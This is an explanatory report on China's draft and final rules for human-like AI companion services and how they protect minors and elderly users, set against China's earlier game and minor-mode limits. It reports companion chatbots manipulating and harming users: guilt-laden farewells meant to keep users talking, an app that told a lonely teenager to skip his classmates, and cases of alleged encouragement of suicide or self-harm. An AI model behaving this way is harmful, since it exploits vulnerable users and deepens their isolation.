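# Protections for minors and elderly users in China's December 2025 draft rules on human-like AI

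## What the draft is and which services it covers

The Interim Measures for the Management of Anthropomorphic AI Interactive Services are Chinese rules for AI products that imitate a person and engage users emotionally, such as virtual companions and role-play characters. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, published them as a draft on 27 December 2025. The draft gives minors and elderly users extra protection. For minors, providers must build a restricted "minor mode", obtain a guardian's consent for some services and let guardians control how the child uses them. Providers must guide elderly users to name an emergency contact, and may not offer them a service that simulates their relatives.

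The final Measures have been in force since 15 July 2026. They changed the rules for minors and elderly users and renumbered the articles. For example, Article 13 covers elderly users in the draft but all kinds of emergencies in the final version.

### The regulator, the legal rank and the dates

Under Article 4 of the draft, the CAC coordinates supervision of these services nationwide, local cyberspace offices do the same in their own areas, and other government departments act within their existing duties. The CAC wrote the draft alone. *Top cyberspace regulator to regulate AI services that offer emotional interaction* (Jiang, 2026) reported that four other central departments joined it in issuing the final Measures: the state planning commission, the industry ministry, the police ministry and the market regulator.

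"Interim measures" of this kind are departmental rules, which individual ministries and agencies issue. They bind companies but rank below both laws, which come from the National People's Congress and its Standing Committee, and administrative regulations, which come from the State Council (the central government). "Interim" means that the regulator may well revise the rules, but neither text has an expiry date. Because of the draft's lower rank, Article 2 gives way wherever a law or administrative regulation provides otherwise, and Article 29 sets its own penalties only for cases that no higher rule covers.

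China has regulated AI mostly at this level, through departmental rules and lesser documents. 解, 任 and 周 (2026), in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, a law-firm survey, trace a series of these from 2022 onwards, all based on general laws about cybersecurity, data security and personal information. 贾 and 龙 (2025), in *《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法（征求意见稿）》速评*, a commentary from the same firm, Han Kun, note that the CAC had to draw its authority for the draft from other laws because China has no dedicated AI statute. Article 1 of the draft lists eight laws and regulations, including the Civil Code and the Regulations on the Protection of Minors in Cyberspace.

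The Cyberspace Administration of China published the draft with a call for comments, *国家互联网信息办公室关于《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)》公开征求意见的通知* (2025), which gave the public until 25 January 2026 to respond by email or post. The draft was never legally binding. The five departments issued the final text on 10 April 2026 as joint Order No. 21, and it took effect on 15 July. Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology regulation, lists the same dates.

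### Who counts as a minor and who as elderly

China's Law on the Protection of Minors defines a minor as anyone under 18. The Personal Information Protection Law also classes the data of children under 14 as sensitive and requires a guardian's consent to handle it, according to Geopolitechs' commentary on the draft, *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* The draft's own guardian-consent rule omits this lower threshold and covers all "minors", so a 17-year-old would need a guardian's consent just as a 9-year-old would. 贾 and 龙 took the omission as a sign of special protection for the whole group. The final Measures restored the threshold of 14 for guardian consent.

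Neither the draft nor the final Measures sets an age for elderly users. The natural reading is 60, the general threshold in the Law on the Protection of the Rights and Interests of the Elderly, but this puts a 61-year-old who still works in the same group as a 90-year-old with dementia. 董 and 汪 (2026), of Xiamen University, make a related criticism of the final Measures in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*. They argue that the Measures group users only by age, so a 40-year-old with a serious mental illness gets no special protection, although such a person may be more at risk than many pensioners.

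Article 12 of the draft requires providers to be able to recognise minors, but not elderly users. Yet Article 11 calls for providers to collect a guardian's or emergency contact's details from elderly users at registration, which they can hardly do without asking everyone's age.

### The draft's definition

Article 2 of the draft sets four conditions, and a service must meet all of them:

- it uses AI technology;
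- the provider offers it to the public in mainland China;
- it simulates human personality traits, patterns of thinking and styles of communication;
- it interacts emotionally with people, through text, images, audio, video or other means.

The condition about the public is fairly clear. On Geopolitechs' reading, it excludes chatbots that a company runs only for its own staff and apps for users abroad. It is less clear whether the rules cover a foreign company that serves users in China. 贾 and 龙 thought the draft could, since Article 2 does not limit providers to Chinese ones. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) leans towards the opposite view of the final text, because the earlier rules on generative AI expressly cover foreign providers and the final Measures do not.

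It is hard to tell which services the draft covers, mainly because it leaves "emotional interaction" undefined. A virtual girlfriend plainly qualifies, but almost any modern chatbot also talks in a human manner and responds with sympathy if a user describes a bad day. Singer and Sheehan (2026), in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them*, concluded that the draft could cover nearly every chatbot on the Chinese market. They found some support for that reading in the draft's structure. Certain duties, including guardian consent, apply only to "emotional companionship services", a term that is also undefined. This narrower category would have little purpose if the whole draft were about companion apps.

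They still doubted that the CAC meant to cover every chatbot. A covered service could not train its models on users' conversations without each user's separate consent, and Chinese companies rely heavily on that data. Applying this rule to every chatbot would hurt an industry that the government wants to grow. But this is an argument about motive, and a company's lawyer could not have relied on it in January 2026.

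It is also unclear whether the draft covers some other products. Geopolitechs suggests that a language tutor might count depending on its purpose, its design and the depth of its relationship with the user, and that a virtual pet would count only if it offered continuing emotional exchange. 贾 and 龙 asked whether purely factual conversation, such as popular science, was outside the draft's scope. The answers affect whether minors and elderly users are protected. A 15-year-old who confides in a general chatbot, for example, gets minor mode only if that chatbot counts as a human-like AI service.

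### Hong Yanqing's test

One detailed proposal came from Hong Yanqing, a legal scholar who sits on TC260, the committee that writes China's technical standards for cybersecurity. Chinese regulators often leave a term vague in the rules and let a standard fill it in later, and by February 2026 TC260 had called for submissions towards a standard to accompany these rules. As Singer and Sheehan describe the proposal, Hong would look for three features in a dialogue:

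- **Active emotion recognition:** the system can recognise the user's emotions, and this capability is switched on.
- **Influence on the output:** what the system recognises changes what it produces.
- **Empathetic style:** the system responds in a "structured empathetic style".

A dialogue with at least two of these features counts as an emotional interaction. The test classifies behaviour, so the rules can cover the same product in one conversation but not in another.

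A system cannot act on emotions it has not recognised, so a system without active recognition can have only one of the three features, the empathetic style, and one is not enough to meet the test. In effect, the test requires emotion recognition plus either of the other two features. Four ordinary products show how this would work.

The draft clearly covers companion apps that read the user's mood, adapt to it and speak as a caring friend or partner, because they have all three features. A possible loophole is an app that plays an affectionate character from a fixed script without trying to read the user's mood. It has only the style, so it would fall outside the draft, although a lonely user might grow just as attached to it.

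A general chatbot may fall under the draft in some exchanges and not in others. Someone who asks it to convert a recipe to metric units gets no emotional interaction. If the same person then writes about a divorce, and the chatbot picks up the distress and softens its answer, recognition and influence on the output are both present. The draft could cover nearly all chatbots or exclude most of them, depending on how strictly "recognition" is read. Large language models infer mood from text as part of producing a reply, usually without a separate component that a company could identify as on or off.

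A homework tutor that marks algebra and adds "well done!" has at most the empathetic style, so the draft does not cover it. If the tutor also detects frustration and offers an easier exercise, it is covered even though it has nothing to do with companionship, because it recognizes an emotion and changes its output in response. This looks like the test's weakest result, since it gives the developer a reason to remove a sensible teaching feature.

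*New rules to reduce emotional dependency on AI* (杨, 2026) describes Chen Xiulan, a 78-year-old retired teacher in Changchun who has talked to her smart speaker every day for two years. She asks about the weather and what to wear, a warm synthetic voice answers, and she thanks it. If the speaker only looks up the forecast, the warm voice is at most an empathetic style, and the exchange falls outside the draft's scope. A newer model that detected sadness in her voice and tried to cheer her up would be covered. Her attachment to the speaker doesn't affect whether the draft applies, because Hong's features all describe the machine.

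The safety measures the draft requires could also make a chatbot look like a service it covers. Article 11 obliges providers to assess users' emotions and to respond with comforting content when they detect serious danger. A provider that added such monitoring to a chatbot as a precaution would give it two of Hong's features. A workable standard would have to disregard safety monitoring when deciding which services are covered, or companies would have a reason not to look for distress at all.

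### The narrower wording of the final Measures

The final Measures contain no such test. Instead, the five departments narrowed the definition by adding the word "sustained" and a list of exclusions. Article 2 now covers services that simulate a natural person's traits and provide sustained emotional interaction, such as emotional care, companionship and support. It excludes customer service, knowledge questions and answers, work assistants, study and education, and scientific research.

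The full text, available in Japanese as City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), excludes these services only if they do not involve sustained emotional interaction, so a company cannot exempt a virtual boyfriend by calling it a study assistant. News reports tend to leave out this condition. Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026), for example, describes the rules as excluding "task-oriented" applications.

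The change mostly helps in deciding which of the four products are covered. The companion app still is. The tutor that notices frustration is now very probably not covered, since offering an easier exercise doesn't amount to a continuing emotional bond. Chen's speaker isn't covered either as long as she asks it for forecasts, because her use is sustained but hardly emotional. The general chatbot is still hard to classify. It mostly answers questions, but a user who returns every night for months to talk about loneliness has what looks a lot like sustained emotional interaction, and the final text doesn't specify how many days, sessions or messages make a habit "sustained".

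董 and 汪 think the core term is still too abstract. They would assess the relationship over time using four factors: whether the exchange continues over many rounds, whether the system tailors itself to the particular user, whether its responses go beyond a task to offer comfort or companionship, and whether the relationship is itself the main purpose. A service would not need to meet all four. They would also list what is covered and what is not, as California's law on companion chatbots does. That law exempts voice assistants in consumer devices that do not sustain a relationship or try to provoke an emotional response. Such a list would settle Chen's case more clearly than Hong's test does. A general chatbot would still require a judgement about its main purpose, which may be unavoidable for a product that people use for many purposes.

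The final Measures also drop the draft's separate class of "emotional companionship services" and instead base the rules for minors on "virtual intimate relationships", such as a virtual partner or relative. They also omit the definition of a provider in Article 30 of the draft, which covered any organisation or individual that used AI to offer a human-like service. 董 and 汪 object that neither text makes clear whether a company that only supplies the underlying model to an app developer is also a provider.

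### The incidents behind the rules

Singer and Sheehan report that a case from Florida comes up often in Chinese policy discussions. In February 2024, a 14-year-old boy there died by suicide after long conversations with a character on Character.AI, a platform where users create and talk to AI personas. His mother sued the company and Google, alleging that he had become deeply attached to the character and that it had encouraged his suicidal thoughts. The parties have since settled. Li Qiangzhi, of a government-affiliated research academy, also referred to lawsuits against Character.AI in an official commentary that accompanied the draft, according to a summary by Geopolitechs.

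In China, the Shanghai internet regulator summoned the operator of Zhumengdao, a companion app, on 19 June 2025. MLex's *China AI chatbot operator summoned by Shanghai regulator over content moderation failures* (2025) reported that the operator was ordered to fix its moderation immediately. Caixin Global (2025) describes the offending material as sexually suggestive, and Sixth Tone adds that it harmed minors. 董 and 汪, relying on Chinese media reports, write that the app had induced a 10-year-old girl to injure herself. The OECD's *AI Virtual Companion Apps Expose Minors to Sexual and Violent Content* (2026), an entry in its database of AI incidents, names the app again in May 2026.

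These cases support some parts of the draft better than others. The Florida case was settled, so no court decided whether the chatbot caused the boy's death. The Shanghai order concerned what the app generated rather than users' dependence on it. Both cases involved children, so they offer no evidence about elderly users, for whom the CAC had to rely on other grounds. Article 6 of the draft encourages providers to develop companionship for the elderly once they have shown it to be safe and reliable, so the CAC did not want to discourage the business as such.

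### The draft's articles on minors and elderly users

The numbers are those of the draft. The corresponding rules in the final Measures, where they survive, are in Articles 12 to 17.

| Draft article | Group | Provision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 11 | Both | Guardian or emergency contact details at registration |
| 12 | Minors | Minor mode, guardian consent and controls, recognition of suspected minors |
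| 13 | Elderly users | Emergency contact, alerts in case of danger, ban on simulated relatives |
| 14 | Minors | Guardian's consent to data sharing, guardian's right to request deletion |
| 15 | Minors | Yearly audit of how the provider handles minors' personal information |

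## China's existing limits on minors' internet use

Most of the draft's tools for protecting minors are older than AI companions. Chinese regulators built them for online games and later extended them to short videos, livestreams, social media and whole phones. Officials call the policy *fangchenmi* (防沉迷), which English texts usually translate as "anti-addiction". But *chenmi* is broader than medical addiction and can also describe a child who plays too much on school nights. The rules therefore limit every minor in advance, without requiring a diagnosis or any sign of a problem.

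This approach avoids a long dispute among researchers. The World Health Organization added "gaming disorder" to its classification of diseases in 2019, but *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming in one segment* (Zendle, Flick and colleagues, 2023) notes that scholars still disagree about whether it is a common behavioural addiction or a symptom of other problems in a person's life. They also disagree about what counts as heavy play. One study set the threshold at two hours a day and another at 30 hours a week.

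### The game limits of 2019 and 2021

China had restricted consoles and arcade machines since 2000 and had required anti-addiction software in online games. The National Press and Publication Administration, which regulates games, introduced the first of the current limits in a notice dated 25 October 2019. The notice capped minors' daily playing time and required every player to register under a real identity. A second notice cut the permitted hours sharply (National Press and Publication Administration, 2021).

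| | From 1 November 2019 | From 1 September 2021 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary days | 1.5 hours, never between 22:00 and 8:00 | 20:00 to 21:00 on Fridays, Saturdays and Sundays; otherwise nothing |
| Public holidays | 3 hours, never between 22:00 and 8:00 | 20:00 to 21:00 |
| Most a minor can play in a week without holidays | 10.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Play without registration | One-hour trial, once every 15 days per device | None |

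The 2019 notice also limits spending, and the 2021 notice left these limits in place. Children under 8 may not spend money in games. Those aged 8 to 15 may spend up to 50 yuan at a time and 200 yuan a month with any one company. For those aged 16 and 17, the limits are 100 and 400 yuan.

To enforce the hours, companies must connect their games to a national identity-checking system. A player enters a name and identity number, the system checks whether that person is an adult, and the game applies the limits to minors. The check does not show whether the person playing is the one whose details were entered.

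An official at the regulator told Xinhua in 2021 that minors were still developing and had poor self-control. The official accepted that some games, such as chess or programming games, could be good for children, and left families to decide how long children play offline games.

### The Law and the 2024 Regulations

Between the two notices, part of the policy moved into national law. The revised Law on the Protection of Minors, in force since 1 June 2021, includes a chapter on the internet. According to Ungovr, a legal reference site, its main duties for companies are to give families ways to manage time, permissions and spending on games, livestreaming, video and social platforms, and to refuse livestream broadcasting accounts to anyone under 16. Users aged 16 or 17 need a guardian's consent for such an account, so the draft's consent rule for companionship services has a precedent. The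 Law also puts the existing ban on online games between 22:00 and 8:00 into statute, so the game regulator cannot relax it by notice.

The State Council added detail in the Regulations on the Protection of Minors in Cyberspace, which took effect on 1 January 2024. Under Article 42, providers of any online product or service may not offer minors anything that induces addiction. They must promptly change content, functions or rules that could cause addiction, and publish an account of their anti-addiction work each year. Companion apps therefore already had a general duty not to cause addiction in minors before the CAC wrote the draft.

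Article 43 more specifically requires providers of games, livestreams, audio and video, social networking "and other" services to build a minor mode that adjusts hours, functions and content to the child's age and gives guardians controls. It is debatable whether "other" covers companion chatbots, which resemble social networking except that the user talks to software instead of people. Article 44 requires the same services to set age-based limits on how much minors can spend per transaction and per day. Article 46 requires identity checks for games and bans providers from renting or selling game accounts to minors.

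The Regulations carry heavier penalties than the draft. A company that breaches Article 42, 43 or 44 loses its illegal gains. It also faces a fine of one to ten times those gains if they reach 1 million yuan, or 100,000 to 1 million yuan if they don't. In serious cases the authorities can close its website or revoke its licence. The draft's penalties are limited to warnings, public criticism, orders to correct violations and suspension of the service. They apply only where higher law has no penalty, so a companion app that deliberately got children addicted could have faced the Regulations' larger fines.

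On 23 January 2026, the CAC and other departments defined which content may harm minors without being illegal, such as material that prompts children to copy dangerous acts. Article 23 of the Regulations had left this definition to them. Their classification measures also cover misuse of minors' images and the risks of recommendation algorithms and generative AI. Potentially harmful content may not appear in products made for minors, or in prominent places such as home pages and pop-ups. In February, the state planning commission and the State Council's office for women and children called for better minor modes, with sensible time limits and more suitable content. Neither document deals with attachment to an AI character.

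### Minor mode, from single apps to whole phones

Minor mode began outside games in 2019, when short-video platforms introduced a "youth anti-addiction system" under the CAC's guidance. Fang Zengquan, Wu Jingjing and Yang Shuyi (2026), of Beijing Normal University, trace its growth in *Development Positioning, Existing Problems, and Innovation Pathways of the Minor Protection Mode*. The early version mostly limited when and how long a child could watch. The mode then spread to social media, news and long-form video, but each app had its own switch, so a child who ran out of time in one could open another.

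Some companies went further than the rules required. In September 2021, ByteDance limited users under 14 to 40 minutes a day on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, between 6 a.m. and 10 p.m., Fox Business reported in *TikTok maker caps screen time for youths in China*.

In August 2023 the CAC proposed a single mode for the whole phone. Under its consultation draft, which Fortune (2023) and Asharq Al-Awsat's *China Proposes to Limit Children's Smartphone Time* describe, the default daily limits depended on age:

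- under 8: 40 minutes;
- 8 to 15: one hour;
- 16 and 17: two hours.

Most services would also stop between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. Parents could change these limits, and emergency and educational apps would be exempt. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *CAC Notice on Seeking Public Comments for the Guidelines* (2023) would require a parent's verification before a child could leave the mode.

The CAC issued the final guidelines on 15 November 2024. They distinguish users under 16 from those under 18, according to Digital Policy Alert. In its announcement, carried by the Shanghai news site Kankanews, the CAC emphasises that users can cap their total daily time online, and presents the guidelines as the first to recommend content by age group. One switch now puts the phone, its apps and the app store into minor mode together. In answers published by 新华社 (2024), the state news agency, the CAC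 called the guidelines a guidance document. The binding duty to provide a minor mode comes from the Regulations, and no rule requires families to turn it on.

The technical standard followed on 2 April 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert. At the end of that month, Honor, OPPO, Vivo, Xiaomi, Douyin, WeChat, Tencent Video and Weibo released user manuals for the new mode, according to MLex's *China officially unveil mobile Internet mode for minors* (2025).

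### What the draft borrows and what is new

The policy first covered AI in a single clause, Article 10 of the 2023 interim measures on generative AI. It requires providers to take effective measures to keep minors from relying too heavily on their services or becoming addicted to them, but does not specify any measures. Singer and Sheehan call the clause vague and found no subsequent enforcement. They regard the December 2025 draft, which adopted much of the existing anti-addiction toolkit with small changes, as the first real use of that toolkit on AI.

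| Tool | Older rule | Draft |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minor mode | Regulations, Article 43 | Article 12 |
| Time limits | Fixed hours for games; adjustable caps in minor mode | Adjustable caps (Article 12); reminder after two hours (Article 17) |
| Spending controls | Fixed caps for games; Regulations, Article 44 | Guardian can block payments (Article 12) |
| Guardian's consent | Livestream accounts at 16 and 17 | Emotional companionship services for all minors (Article 12) |
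| Deletion of a child's data at a guardian's request | Regulations, Article 34 | Article 14, for chat records |
| Yearly audit of minors' data | Regulations, Article 37 | Article 15 |

The draft is looser than the game rules in that it sets no daily maximum for minors and no hours at which they must stop. The two-hour reminder applies to users of all ages, who can dismiss it and continue.

Unlike the existing limits, the draft treats a user's relationship with the AI as a source of harm. Article 9 forbids providers to design a service to replace users' social contact, control their psychology or make them dependent. Article 11 requires providers to assess how dependent a user has become, and Article 16 requires them to remind users that they are talking to an AI. Article 12 lets a guardian block a particular character, which suggests that screen time is not the only concern. The full text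 in Geopolitechs' translation contains no weekly timetable like the one in the game rules.

The change makes sense because time limits work best when harm builds up with use, as with lost sleep or neglected homework. A chatbot can encourage a distressed child to self-harm within ten minutes, and a child who has come to prefer an AI partner to friends may still feel that way after logging off. Liu Xiaochun (2025), a law professor at the University of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, argues in *从限制到调控* that children's use of AI is unusually interactive and private, and that AI serves them as both a tool and a gateway to other things. Blocking it outright would also take away homework help.

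But a child's relationship with a chatbot is much harder to regulate than the hours when a child can play games. The older rules were crude, but companies knew when they had complied, and an inspector can check with a test account whether a game closes at 9 p.m. To check whether a chatbot is replacing a child's friends, someone has to interpret private conversations and know something about the child's life outside the app.

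### A 15-year-old on a Tuesday evening

To see how these limits differ, suppose a 15-year-old picks up a phone at 9 p.m. on an ordinary Tuesday.

Under the 2021 notice, an online game must refuse a child who tries to play just after 9 p.m. on an ordinary Tuesday. Even on Fridays, the notice allows play only from 8 to 9 p.m. Under the 2019 notice, the same child could have played until 10 p.m. if any of that day's 90 minutes remained. Parents still decide whether a child can play offline games.

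The child can probably use a video app in minor mode. Under the one-hour limit that the CAC proposed in 2023 for this age group, the child could watch for an hour or until 10 p.m., whichever came first. A parent could allow more. ByteDance's 40-minute limit on Douyin doesn't apply because the child is over 14. If nobody has switched on minor mode, the child's viewing that evening is unlimited.

Under the draft, the child could talk to a companion chatbot if a guardian had consented. The app would display a reminder at login that the companion is an AI, but it would not have to close at any particular time. If the conversation ran without a break, a reminder to stop would appear at 11 p.m., an hour after the proposed cut-off for a phone in minor mode. A parent could set an earlier limit in the app or on the phone. Without one, the chatbot would be available all night, while the game would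 be closed.

The final Measures instead forbid virtual partners and virtual relatives for minors at any hour. For other companions, however, a 15-year-old no longer needs a guardian's consent, because that requirement now stops at 14.

### Whether the game limits reduced play

The largest study of the limits found no sign that they worked. Zendle and colleagues used data from Unity, a company whose software many developers use to build games and record playing time. The data covered about 7 billion hours of play in China, across more than a million games, in the 11 weeks before and the 11 weeks after the 2019 notice took effect. The researchers classed a profile's play as heavy in a given week if it exceeded four hours a day on six days.

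On average, 0.77% of profiles played heavily each week before the limits and 0.88% afterwards. Mean playing time rose from 1.64 to 1.76 hours a week. The odds of heavy play rose by a factor of 1.14, well below the factor of 2 that the researchers had set in advance as the smallest meaningful change. Countries with no new rules, including Belgium, Poland and Russia, had larger increases over the same weeks, so there is no reason to think the limits backfired.

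The researchers also followed 10,000 profiles that had played in all 22 weeks. These profiles were somewhat more likely to play heavily once the limits were in force, after allowing for a gradual decline. The sample included players who seemed to be in China before the limits and abroad afterwards, possibly because they had started using a VPN to get around the rules.

Zendle and colleagues conclude that an ineffective policy is the most plausible explanation. Their data can't quite bear that, because Unity does not record players' ages. They themselves cite a figure from Tencent, China's largest games company, that minors accounted for only 6.4% of playing time on its games in September 2020. If the share was similar in the Unity games, and every minor had stopped playing overnight, the average would have fallen by about six minutes a week. The actual average rose by about seven. Ordinary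 changes in how much adults play could therefore have hidden a complete success. (The Tencent figure dates from after the 2019 limits, so minors may have had a larger share before them.)

The same problem affects their check on the 2021 limits, when the share of heavy play rose from 0.44% to 0.59%. The weeks before that change included the school summer holiday, so children would probably have played less in September even without a new rule. The total rose anyway, which suggests that adults dominate the data.

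The study shows that the limits had no large effect on overall play in these games. The games come mostly from small developers, which may lack the means to check identities, and regulators would struggle to inspect thousands of them. Children may also have moved to them from the big companies' games. New installations fell slightly after the limits, which suggests that few children opened extra accounts, but that figure would not include children who borrowed a parent's existing account.

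### What children reported after 2021

Surveys, by contrast, can single out children, but they depend on what the children admit. Zhou, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Compliance and alternative behaviors of heavy gamers in adolescents*, questioned pupils in December 2021, three months after the one-hour rule began. They recruited through teachers they knew and selected 430 pupils aged 9 to 18 who had played for at least two hours a day before the rule. These pupils had then averaged three and a half hours a day, more than the new rule allows in a week.

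The researchers counted 84.7% of the pupils as compliant. About 14% used a relative's identity to play, and 3% rented an account. Pupils were more likely to break the rule if they lived in rural areas or if their parents often interrupted family time to look at a screen. The true rate of evasion may well be higher, since the children were asked about breaking a national rule in a survey their teachers had introduced. A quarter of the sample did not feel restricted at all, which is hard to reconcile with a supposed drop from over three hours a day to three hours a week.

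When a game was closed to the surveyed pupils, 59% watched short videos, 23% played other games without limits and 20% watched livestreams of games, while 36% played sports. Pupils could choose several answers, so the results don't show how much time moved from one activity to another. They are still a reason to expect that some children shut out of games and videos will turn to a chatbot if it is the only option left.

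A follow-up study, *High compliance and reduced online gaming time among Chinese adolescents* (Zhou, Liao and colleagues, 2025), widened the analysis to 2,715 pupils with an average age of just under 11. Compliance was 93.6%, and reported playing time fell from 60 to about 44 minutes a day. This drop of more than a quarter is the best evidence that the 2021 limits reduced children's play. But 44 minutes a day is about five hours a week, which exceeds the legal maximum of three hours of online games in an ordinary week. The researchers explain that the reported time may include offline games. If it does, compliance could be as high as they found; otherwise, many of the pupils counted as compliant were playing online outside the permitted hours.

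### The industry's figures and borrowed accounts

The companies' figures are far more favourable. Tencent reported that minors accounted for a record low of 0.2% of playing time in its domestic games in 2024, down from 6.4% in September 2020. Fang, Wu and Yang cite this as evidence that compulsory time limits still work well on minors. The regulator has pointed to its enforcement in 2020, when it checked more than 10,000 games and took action against over 50 companies.

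The fall in Tencent's figure is too large to dismiss, and it is plausible for a company that can afford to check identities properly. But the figure counts only players whom Tencent knows to be minors. A 12-year-old who plays on a grandmother's account is counted as an adult, so the figure falls when a child borrows an account as well as when a child stops playing. Big companies have added face scans at login and during play to catch such borrowing, but the scans don't help if the adult is willing to look into the camera for the child.

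The research institute of a Guangdong financial media group (南方财经全媒体集团合规科技研究院) examined 20 mobile games in *20款手游未成年人保护机制测评（2022）* (2022). All 20 had strengthened their controls, but a tester could still get around many of them with a rented or bought account. In the 2025 survey that Fang, Wu and Yang draw on, 22% of minors considered the game limits ineffective because there were many ways around them.

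The evidence suggests that the limits cut play on children's own accounts at the large companies, and that some of that time moved to relatives' accounts, smaller games and short videos. Nobody has measured how much moved. A convincing measurement would need data linking playing time to players' actual ages, which no independent researcher has had.

### How many families use minor mode

Most minors don't use minor mode regularly. In the same 2025 survey, 23.9% always or often used it, and 48.3% had never used it or did not know about it. Only 27% of parents often switched it on for their children. As for spending limits, 30.5% of minors found them very effective, but 45.3% knew nothing about them.

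Fang, Wu and Yang don't give the sample size or say how respondents were chosen, so the percentages are rough. The phone-wide mode was also new in 2025, and use may have grown since. The CAC was more positive in its 2023 consultation notice, reporting that uptake of the earlier modes was rising steadily and crediting them with helping to prevent addiction. The two accounts are consistent if uptake started very low.

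The three researchers blame the product more than the parents. In minor mode, an app offers mainly science programmes and lessons, and blocks much of the chatting and posting that teenagers go online for. The mode also earns platforms little, so they have few reasons to improve it. Most apps still rely on users to enter their own age, and children can often avoid minor mode by opening a second account or browsing as a guest. The researchers want fewer blanket restrictions and more freedom for older children. Liu likewise argues for replacing a system based on restrictions with one that uses AI to adjust protection to each child.

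These proposals might make the mode more attractive to a 15-year-old, but they require platforms to know much more about each child, including age, interests and habits. They also do little for children whose parents never open the settings. The draft addresses that gap more directly by requiring providers to switch suspected minors into minor mode without waiting for a parent.

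## Dependence: what providers must detect and what the evidence shows

The draft's rules on dependence protect every user of a human-like AI service, whatever their age. These rules include the limits on design in Article 9, the assessment of dependence in Article 11 and the reminders in Articles 16 and 17. The special rules for minors and elderly users apply in addition.

### What counts as dependence

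The draft uses both *yilai* (依赖), meaning dependence, and *chenmi*, the broad term for addiction in the game rules, but defines neither. Article 11 refers to a user's degree of dependence, so some dependence must be acceptable. Article 16 requires a special reminder only when dependence becomes "excessive" or the user shows a tendency towards addiction. The draft gives no figure or list of symptoms for deciding when this has happened.

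Dependence overlaps with heavy use, attachment and distress, but a person can have any of these without being dependent. Heavy use means only that someone spends many hours on the service. Attachment is fondness for the companion, which may be harmless. Distress is how the user feels at the time, and may have no connection to the service. For example, someone whose mother has just died may write to a chatbot in despair on the first day of using it. Article 9 is directed against services that replace social contact or control users psychologically, which suggests that users are dependent only when they can't easily do without the service and are losing something because of it.

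The World Health Organization's criteria for gaming disorder are more exact. They require that the player has lost control over gaming, puts it ahead of other interests and continues despite harm, normally for at least 12 months. The CAC did not adopt this test for AI companions. It would probably be too strict for a rule meant to prevent harm, because a provider would normally not have to show a pop-up until the user had been suffering harm for a year.

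Article 17 requires providers to prompt users to pause after two hours of continuous use, but one long session is almost no evidence of dependence. Someone who talks to an AI character for three hours on a Sunday may be writing a story with it and may not open the app again for a month.

In the China Youth Daily report *为什么一些孩子觉得AI“更懂我”*, 邹 and 刘 (2026) describe a 16-year-old from Sichuan they call Li Yihang, who talks to AI for more than three hours a day. He often can't sleep, and one night in April he was still chatting at about 3 a.m. His teachers say he hardly speaks at school. He told the reporters that he had few friends and that his parents were too busy to listen properly. Loneliness may have led him to the app, and the app may now be making it easier for him to stay lonely, as his father suspects.

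Twenty minutes every night for a year is harder to judge. It adds up to about 122 hours, which Li would reach in six weeks, and no session would trigger the two-hour prompt. The habit could be as harmless as keeping a diary, or it could be the only conversation in which the user confides anything. Breaks in the routine could help a provider tell which. The provider could see from usage logs whether the user skips nights, but it could learn only from the conversations whether the user leaves friends early to get home to the chatbot.

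Chen Xiulan, 78, has talked to her smart speaker every day for two years. 杨 reports that she also asks the AI assistant on her phone whether her blood pressure medicine is safe with cold medicine, and whether she can eat sweet potatoes for breakfast with diabetes. Her children can't always be with her, and she feels more at ease with the speaker around. She clearly relies on it, but whether she relies on it too much depends on what she would be doing otherwise. She loses little if she would otherwise sit in silence, but a good deal if she stops calling her daughter because she finds the speaker more patient.

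A more isolated woman of the same age would have even less contact to lose, so almost any product sold to the loneliest users would pass a test that measured only lost friendships. A better test for her would be whether she has become less willing to see people when they offer to visit. Chen's medical questions involve a different danger, since a wrong answer about her pills could hurt her the first time she asked.

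### The ban on designing for dependence

Article 9 of the draft requires providers to be able to protect users' mental health, guide them on emotional boundaries and warn them about dependence. It also forbids providers from having a "design goal" of replacing social contact, controlling users psychologically or inducing addiction and dependence.

The word "goal" weakens this rule. Every company with a subscription product wants its customers to come back, but few would write "make users dependent" in a planning document. An AI companion can also learn clingy behaviour without anyone intending it, if the company trains the model on the replies that users like best. Li's app told him that he needn't talk to his classmates and could just talk to it instead. That looks like an attempt to replace social contact, but an inspector would still have to show that the provider designed the service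 to do this, perhaps from internal targets or the instructions given to the model.

The final Measures keep this ban in Article 10, where it covers "service goals". Article 8 adds a ban on conduct. In City-Yuwa's translation, providers may not cater excessively to users in a way that induces emotional dependence or addiction and harms their real relationships. A provider could therefore break this rule through what its chatbot does, regardless of the provider's goals. The wording leaves some doubt about whether excessive catering is enough, or whether a regulator must also show dependence and damage to a relationship. If the regulator must show all three, the new ban will be hard to enforce except in extreme cases.

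Obstructing a user who wants to leave is much easier to identify. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas et al., 2025) examined 1,200 farewells on popular companion apps. More than a third of the apps' replies used tactics such as guilt or hints that the user would miss something. In experiments with US adults, such replies kept people talking after they had said goodbye, often because they felt curious or angry. Enjoyment did not explain the effect. In Legal Affairs Reference's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026), Fudan University researcher Xin Yanyan warns that the same practice can feed emotional addiction over time.

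Article 18 of the draft required emotional companionship services to stop promptly when a user asked to leave. Article 19 of the final Measures extends this rule to every human-like AI service and specifically bars providers from continuing the conversation to keep the user there. An inspector can test compliance in a minute by typing "goodbye" and checking whether the service tries to prolong the conversation.

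### Assessing emotion and dependence

The first paragraph of Article 11 requires providers to be able to recognise a user's state. They must assess the user's emotions and degree of dependence while protecting privacy, and take "necessary measures" when they find extreme emotions and addiction. Later paragraphs cover emergencies such as suicide threats.

Emotion is easier to detect than dependence, because users in distress often say so and a language model can recognize this from a few lines. Dependence develops over weeks and concerns life outside the app, so a provider has to infer it from indirect signs. These might include longer sessions, late-night use, failed attempts to stop, or remarks such as "you're the only one I can talk to". None of these signs is reliable alone, since a night-shift nurse, for example, may chat at 4 a.m. because that is when she gets home.

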